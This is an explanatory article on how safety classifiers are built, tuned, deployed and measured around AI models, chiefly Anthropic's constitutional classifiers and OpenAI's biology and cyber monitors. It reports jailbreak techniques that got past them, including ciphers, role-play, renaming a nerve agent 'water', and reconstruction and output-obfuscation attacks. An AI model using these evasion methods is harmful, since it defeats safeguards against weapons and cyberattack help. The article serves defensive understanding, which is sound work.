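# Adoption of Input and Output Safety Classifiers in Deployed AI Products

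## What safety classifiers are and where they sit in an AI product

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or internal signals for harmful content. In an AI product, it works alongside the large language model that writes the answers. When a user sends a question to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the classifier scores the question, the reply or both. Developers use these classifiers to detect content ranging from sexual material involving children to instructions for biological weapons. Some run inside the products of large AI companies, where most users notice them only when one blocks a request. Others are downloads or web services that a small software firm can add to its own application.

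It is hard to establish how widely safety classifiers are used, partly because "we use a classifier" can describe either a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a system that only logs its results, which nobody reviews.

### The path of a request

A request first passes through an input classifier, which reads the main model's input. That input can include much more than the user's last message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, explains that the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

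If the request passes, the main model starts writing an answer, which another classifier can check. An output classifier reads only the answer, so it can miss harm that is apparent only in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the question. An exchange classifier reduces this problem by reading the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It can do this while the main model is still writing, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time.

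An activation classifier, or probe, reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Since the model has already computed them, the check adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model doing the same job.

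To reduce computing costs, developers often screen traffic with a small classifier and use a larger model only on some of it. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues had a probe score every exchange and pass about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Together, the two flagged 0.05% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method that relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model only for scores in between. On cyberattack prompts, this method could miss fewer attacks than the language model alone while using the language model less than 10% of the time.

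OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. In some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause the answer midway while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the text resumes.

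The product then uses the scores to decide whether to allow the answer, flag it (record the exchange and let it through), block it, or fall back (send the request to a less capable model). For example, Fable requests about offensive hacking techniques fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic blocks outright any attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler intervention, which steers the main model's answer by adding instructions to its prompt when a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware.

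Some misuse becomes visible only later, so developers also review their logs. A user can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges this weakness of prompted classifiers. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for patterns across an account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and it can suspend or ban those accounts. These reviews depend on logs, so reviewers have little to examine under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers.

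### Why developers add classifiers to refusal training

Refusal training teaches the main model to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals or reward it for answers that human or AI graders prefer. The learned behavior is stored in the main model's own parameters, so there is no second model and no separate score to inspect.

People can get around a model's safety training with prompts or undo it with further training. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards, may rephrase a forbidden request or bury it in another context. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. OpenAI tested its main models, without their production classifiers, on a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3% of the time.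 OpenAI designed the prompts to break earlier models, so the lower figure reflects how often a determined attacker could expect Sol to refuse without classifiers, not how it behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI kept the classifiers despite Astra's score, and trained the model's biology refusals separately from them "to decorrelate" the two safeguards. As a hypothetical example, suppose the refusals and the classifier each miss one attack in twenty. If their failures are independent, one attack in 400 gets past both, but if the same attacks defeat both, the classifier adds nothing. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes.

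Classifiers are also easier to change than the main model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which changed the behaviour users saw without changing the main model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's testing.

Refusal training still has two advantages over a separate classifier. First, a trained model can answer the safe part of a question and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI calls this approach safe-completions and considers it better suited than a yes-or-no refusal to subjects such as biology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons. Second, refusal training is part of the model that people download, whereas a separate classifier is missing unless the new operator installs one.

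### Measuring errors when harm is rare

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Three ratios describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Recall and false-positive rate can both look excellent while precision is very low. If 20 of one million exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 19 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless exchanges, so under 2% of its roughly 1,019 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one harmless exchange in 50,000.

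In general, if π is the share of harmful items, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, the harmless majority accounts for most of the denominator. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures the effect on detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored 0.879 out of 1 on a standard measure that ignores how rare attacks are. At an attack rate of 2%, which is a thousand times the rate in the example above, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

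Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same million exchanges.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
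| Low | 100% | 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches one more harmful exchange but adds 9,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the exchange could lead to and how a false alarm affects the user. An unnecessary second check delays the answer by a fraction of a second, a fallback lowers its quality somewhat, and a block leaves the user without one.

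Developers differ in how they decide what a classifier blocks. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier that also blocked some almost certainly harmless requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade. Anthropic also considers account trust signals when refining the safeguards on its Opus 5 models, so what is blocked may differ between users.

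Counting flags is also an unreliable way to measure misuse when misuse is rare. In the worked example, the classifier raises 1,019 flags for 20 harmful exchanges, so the raw count is about fifty times too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule that, for rare violations, the relative error is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true share of violations, and recall has little effect on it.

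To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers vary the threshold from strict to lenient, plot precision against recall at each setting, and take the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1. One that guesses at random scores the share of harmful items in the test set, which is 0.5 on a balanced set but 0.09 when there are ten harmless items for every harmful one (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). An AUPRC of 0.8 is unremarkable on a test set that is 70% harmful and very good on one that is 1% harmful. Abbasi and colleagues warn against comparing AUPRC scores across test sets with different shares of harmful items. In the evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than is likely in a deployed product.

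### Release channels and the off switch

The same model can reach users through a consumer app, the developer's API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), a cloud platform, or downloadable weights. Who controls the classifier depends on the route.

In a consumer app, the developer controls whether safety checks run. Fable users can turn off automatic fallback in their settings, but the check still runs, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead of moving it to another model. On the API, the developer still runs its misuse checks on its own servers, but the customer decides what happens when a request is blocked. Anthropic leaves fallback off there by default, and until the customer configures it, their software receives a notice that the model stopped. The customer also decides whether to add further filters to the application.

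Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry put another company between the developer and the customer, which can delay changes to classifiers. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, its own apps and API received the new version first, and the cloud platforms were to receive it later. In the meantime, two customers could use the same model with different versions of the classifier. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier. The developer can publish a guard model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but cannot make anyone install it.

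Even one channel can have exceptions. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra for agents that exceed their instructions, and it covers the newer Responses API but not the older Chat Completions API. Trusted access programmes also give vetted biologists or security researchers looser restrictions, though OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

### Content moderation and misuse classifiers

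Two concerns have driven adoption. One is harmful material that even a weak model can produce, such as hate speech, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. General content moderation targets this material and was adopted early. Since 2022, OpenAI has offered outside developers a free moderation endpoint, a web service that returns harm scores for the content they send. OpenAI (2025) says its own products use real-time classifiers for text, images and audio, backed by human reviewers and by tools that detect known child abuse material.

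Misuse classifiers target severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, and they spread when models became capable enough to help cause those harms. Gülen's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological and chemical threats alongside its o3 and o4-mini models. Two months later, OpenAI outlined stronger biology safeguards because its models were approaching the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to measured capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and each launch since has brought stronger cyber safeguards.

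A company can therefore have a mature filter for abusive language and none for weapons, or the reverse. The two filters also have different error problems, because requests for serious help with a biological weapon are presumably far rarer than insults and can closely resemble legitimate laboratory work.

### A ladder of adoption

Companies seldom make clear which of these arrangements they mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) observes that developers' safety frameworks list input and output monitoring among their general safeguards without specifying how it works. Kramár and colleagues write that misuse probes now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, but that statement alone leaves open whether the probes block answers or only record a score.

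Five rungs separate the weaker claims from the stronger ones:

1. A tool is on offer. Customers can call a moderation endpoint or download Llama Guard, and may do neither.
2. The classifier is on by default, so that avoiding it takes a deliberate step.
3. It covers all traffic, across every release channel, interface and type of account.
4. It blocks, meaning that its verdict stops or reroutes a response.
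5. The developer publishes its performance, with error rates and a description of the data behind them.

The order of the rungs is rough because a classifier can block on one channel and be absent from another, or reach the fifth rung before the fourth. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues published came from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial in which a classifier scores live traffic but nothing is done with the results.

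## What Anthropic reports about its classifiers for weapons and cyber misuse

The classifier in that December 2025 trial belongs to the second generation of a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The company built the first generation to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it now runs similar classifiers against cyberattacks. It has published the training method, several rounds of attack tests and some refusal rates, which puts its weapons classifiers on the fifth rung of the ladder. Almost all the numbers come from tests that Anthropic designed and ran.

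### How a constitutional classifier is made

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. In the chemical weapons version, the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifier refuses too many harmless questions.

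Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" model, one it has not trained to refuse, to turn the rules into training examples. The model writes requests that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and a second model filters out accidental refusals. Software creates variations of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also uses descriptions of existing jailbreaks to generate new ones, including attacks that unfold over several turns. Finally, the researchers add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

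The researchers fine-tune two language models on these data, one as an input classifier and the other as an output classifier. The input classifier learns to block forbidden requests and attempts to agree on a code with the main model, since a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier has to predict that label from the opening of the answer alone, however short. In simplified form, training minimizes

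loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The first term keeps the model practicing ordinary text prediction, which helps prevent it from overfitting to the examples, and λ sets how much that counts.

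In use, the system ends the answer the first time pₜ crosses the threshold, even if every later score would have been low. To prepare the classifier for this, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest score so far during training.

This training method makes the classifiers fairly easy to update. To cover a new danger or stop blocking a harmless topic, Anthropic edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains, as it did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

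### The first tests

Anthropic tests mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get past the safeguards for most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic reasons that a novice building a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell which ones are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps (a number chosen here for illustration) and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers about 0.6% of the time. The independence assumption is weak because a universal jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the others too, which would remove most of the protection from having many steps.

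For the first test, Anthropic guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers and invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. It counted 183 of them as active. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000 hours". Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports, but no jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

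The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually an error in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The researchers reran a sample of the attack prompts with different protections in place. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, 14% against a model with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that even the helpful-only model gave answers of little use. Still, the comparison suggests that refusal training did little against these attacks and that the input classifier accounted for most of the reduction.

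A second version, designed to be practical, used smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Anthropic found that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That increase, about 19 refusals, was not statistically significant.

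The 0.38-point figure and the 3,000 hours of attacks therefore refer to different classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN rules from the first test, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. The 0.38-point figure is lower partly because that classifier used a narrower set of rules.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its classifiers guarding eight chemical weapons questions. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about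 3,700 hours on the challenge, and that all 13,960 visitors together spent over 10,000 hours.

The demo was easier to beat than a real product because an automated grader told attackers whether their answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. It still gave a useful estimate of how much work a break required. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, a little over a working week for a skilled and motivated person.

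### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers that can block requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had launched under ASL-2, but Opus 4 launched under the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic adopted these safeguards as a precaution and to gain experience before they became necessary, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

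Anthropic deliberately focused the classifiers narrowly on long, end-to-end help with CBRN weapons. It did not design them to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, and they did not cover cyberattacks.

Slower classifiers examine conversations afterwards, and they can be more powerful because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also exempts some customers from real-time blocking after checking their organization and its security by hand, so real-time blocking did not cover all Opus 4 traffic from the beginning. Its account of how the standard is met on other companies' platforms is confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm full coverage, the third rung of the ladder, from Anthropic's reports.

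Before the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had drawn out harmful detail in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the system in the first red-team test. They blocked far fewer questions in two public sets on hazardous knowledge, 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had not expected them to block every question in these sets, which exclude the most dangerous material. The company also cautioned that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the public demo and tuned for fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to break.

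Much of Anthropic's safety case depends on fixing the classifier quickly when attackers get past it. In one experiment, Anthropic took about 16,000 red-team prompts, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour and evaluation another one or two, although deploying the retrained classifier could take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

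Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. No measurements yet support this prediction, and its upper end would leave the model exposed a fifth of the time. Anthropic, which had just adopted a classifier-guarded system, also wrote in the same document that such systems were "not the standard approach used for LLMs" at the time.

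### The nuclear classifier

Much of the knowledge needed to write good rules about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic's usual method was not enough on its own. The company built a separate classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Department of Energy laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels.

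The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because every error was a miss, and misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts but only 3.8% of the whole set. The test therefore included few harmless prompts that the classifier could have wrongly flagged. With 100 harmless prompts, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. On live traffic, false flags at that rate would far outnumber the real cases.

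The classifier produced false positives in deployment. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic describes it as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic", and does not claim that it covers all conversations or that its output blocks an answer.

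### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues began work on the second generation of classifiers by looking for weaknesses in the first. In a "reconstruction attack", the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an "output obfuscation attack", the model disguises its answer, as in the food-flavorings example. Both methods can make the model less competent. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

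Anthropic first tried an exchange classifier, which was harder to fool than the earlier pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute. To reduce this, it built a cascade of a small classifier and a larger one. In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier for the first check.

The table gives their results for the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

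| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would require roughly 1% extra computing.

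#### Where the savings come from

The average cost of checking an exchange in a cascade is

cost = cheap check + share escalated × expensive check.

If the larger classifier uses 100 units of compute per check, the small classifier in the first cascade, at about a third of the size, uses about 33. The small classifier escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average compute is 33 + 0.10 × 100 = 43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

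Reducing the large classifier's compute would therefore save little. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, would save more. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average compute is 0 + 0.055 × 100 = 5.5 units, about an eighth of the previous figure. The table shows the same eightfold drop, from 27.8 to 3.5.

The compute required now depends almost entirely on the share of exchanges the probe escalates. Doubling that share would double the compute, whereas in the earlier cascade it would have added less than a quarter. Both cascades can also miss harmful exchanges, because the second-stage classifier never sees those that the first stage lets through.

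#### How the probe learns

The probe itself is a simple formula. At token t it computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the list of the main model's activations at that token, and w and b are numbers learned in training. A high zₜ points to harm. Since one odd token could produce a high score by accident, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training, and in use they keep a running average.

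They also had to deal with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. If two answers share the same first paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe toward a useless 50% score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weighting favors high scores. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can score the opening paragraph low with little penalty. A high score in a harmless answer counts heavily because, in use, a single alarm can end the response.

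For escalated exchanges, the final score is 55% probe and 45% large classifier. The mixture did better than either component alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's scores than another text-reading classifier's did, so the probe caught some attacks that the large classifier missed. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

#### How strong the evidence is

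Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty rules between some of the rounds. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

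The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 research version. But the first-generation system in the table was already at 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clear gain from the last step was lower cost, which matters for adoption because a classifier that adds 1% to the bill is much easier to run on every request than one that adds 24%.

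### Claude Fable 5 and the move to fallback

Until 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers covered a small set of weapons questions that hardly any user would ask. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

The company gave two reasons for broadening the biology rules. First, it had become concerned about well-resourced groups, whereas the ASL-3 rules dealt mainly with novices. Second, the model could now do real laboratory science. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell and outperformed specialized protein models, even though it had no specific training for the task. The same skill is useful for gene therapy and potentially for designing dangerous viruses, so a rule that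 blocks only obvious weapons questions would miss it.

The cyber classifiers cover the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Because some requests are only monitored, some flags have no effect the user would notice, even within one product.

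A fourth classifier, which drew less attention at launch, screens for work that would speed up the development of frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when this safeguard was active. It made the model less effective at such work without switching to another model, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Within 48 hours, Anthropic reversed this and began visibly switching flagged requests to an Opus model.

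Fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 made such broad rules tolerable, because a user whose request was wrongly flagged still got an answer. At launch, fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the user received a notice each time. Fallback also limits the safety benefit, because an attacker whom the classifier catches still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. On Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards on performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

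#### Attacks on the cyber classifiers

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests when fallback was turned off, meaning that flagged requests got no answer. Those tests did not include any attempts to evade the classifiers. In a separate evaluation, an outside partner sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests.

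In a harder test, against determined attackers, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, "made progress towards one" in a brief initial testing window. That partial success deserves weight because it came quickly and from independent experts. Anthropic later said that pre-launch testing, including work by the US government and private testers, had totaled thousands of hours and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also said that it suspects perfect resistance is currently impossible for any provider.

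Even a narrower jailbreak caused trouble. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, reasoning that some unlock only minor bad behavior and others a wide range of harmful help. It also opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

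The company's later test results use this scale. For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Less severe jailbreaks may still exist, and this finding is not the same as "no universal jailbreak".

#### Changes up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since narrowed the cyber rules. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need to do before they can fix them. Requests to write exploits, test a network by breaking into it, or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from allowing a category of work, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

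Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking than its predecessor, which was a reason for stricter blocking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to prohibited ones. As a result, Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers are still more likely to fire than those on Claude Opus 5.

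Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, keeps the fallback design, but the fallback model now depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

### The same model with fewer restrictions

Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable under another name, Claude Mythos, with some classifiers relaxed. The two have identical weights, so the differences in their behavior come from the safeguards around them. The classifiers therefore allow Anthropic to sell one model to the general public and to security specialists on different terms.

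At the June launch, Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, access to Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers. It planned to give biologists separate access without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones. Anthropic intended to keep some safeguards in place for both groups.

By September, Anthropic was taking applications through two programs, the Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional research and development. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organizations, and the cyber program still covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organizations could apply for Mythos through expanded versions of both programs. The cyber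 program now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Exemptions create a weak point because someone could steal an exempt customer's access key. Anthropic identified this risk in its 2025 safeguards report and said it monitors exempt customers' usage and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

### Which Claude models carry which classifiers

Anthropic's announcements and system cards give the following picture of real-time classifiers on the main models.

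| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Narrow set of weapons requests | None announced |
| Opus 4.6 | Narrow set of weapons requests | No blocking classifier |
| Opus 5 | Narrower than on Fable | Yes, but allows searching source code for flaws |
| Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Most requests | Exploits and other offensive tasks |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Life sciences research and development | Exploits, penetration testing and scanning of compiled programs |
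| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Yes, with fallback to Opus 5 | Yes, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Relaxed for vetted life scientists | Relaxed for vetted security teams |

Some entries are inferences. The biology entry for Opus 4.6 is based on the Fable 5 system card, which states that the ASL-3 classifiers for chemical and biological weapons run on "all recent frontier models" without listing them. The entry for Opus 5 is based on the fact that it answers the biology requests Fable passes to it. Opus 5.5 evidently has classifiers for both biology and cyber misuse, because Anthropic marks its cyber and protein-design scores as "without safeguards". It is unclear whether "recent frontier models" includes the smaller Haiku models.

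## What OpenAI reports about the classifiers around its own models

OpenAI, like Anthropic, first applied misuse classifiers to biological weapons and later to cyberattacks, but it discloses different things about them than Anthropic does. It says little about how it trains them, but it does state which conversations they cover and, for GPT-5.6, what share of dangerous material they caught in testing.

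### From biology to cybersecurity

In July 2025, three months after it put a monitor on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for the user. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring was always on and had two stages, and that its system-level protections covered 100% of the product's traffic. OpenAI thus explicitly claimed the third rung of the ladder, but only for this product.

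To define dangerous biology for the monitor, OpenAI drew up a taxonomy with help from outside experts. Its most serious category, biological weaponization, covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as hiding a DNA order from suppliers' screening. The high-risk dual use category covers substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. General explanations that would not let anyone do laboratory work count as low-risk.

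OpenAI used this one taxonomy to train the model's refusals, build the monitor and find accounts for human review. This limits how independent the safeguards can be. The company trains the refusals and classifiers separately, but a danger missing from the taxonomy would probably get past both.

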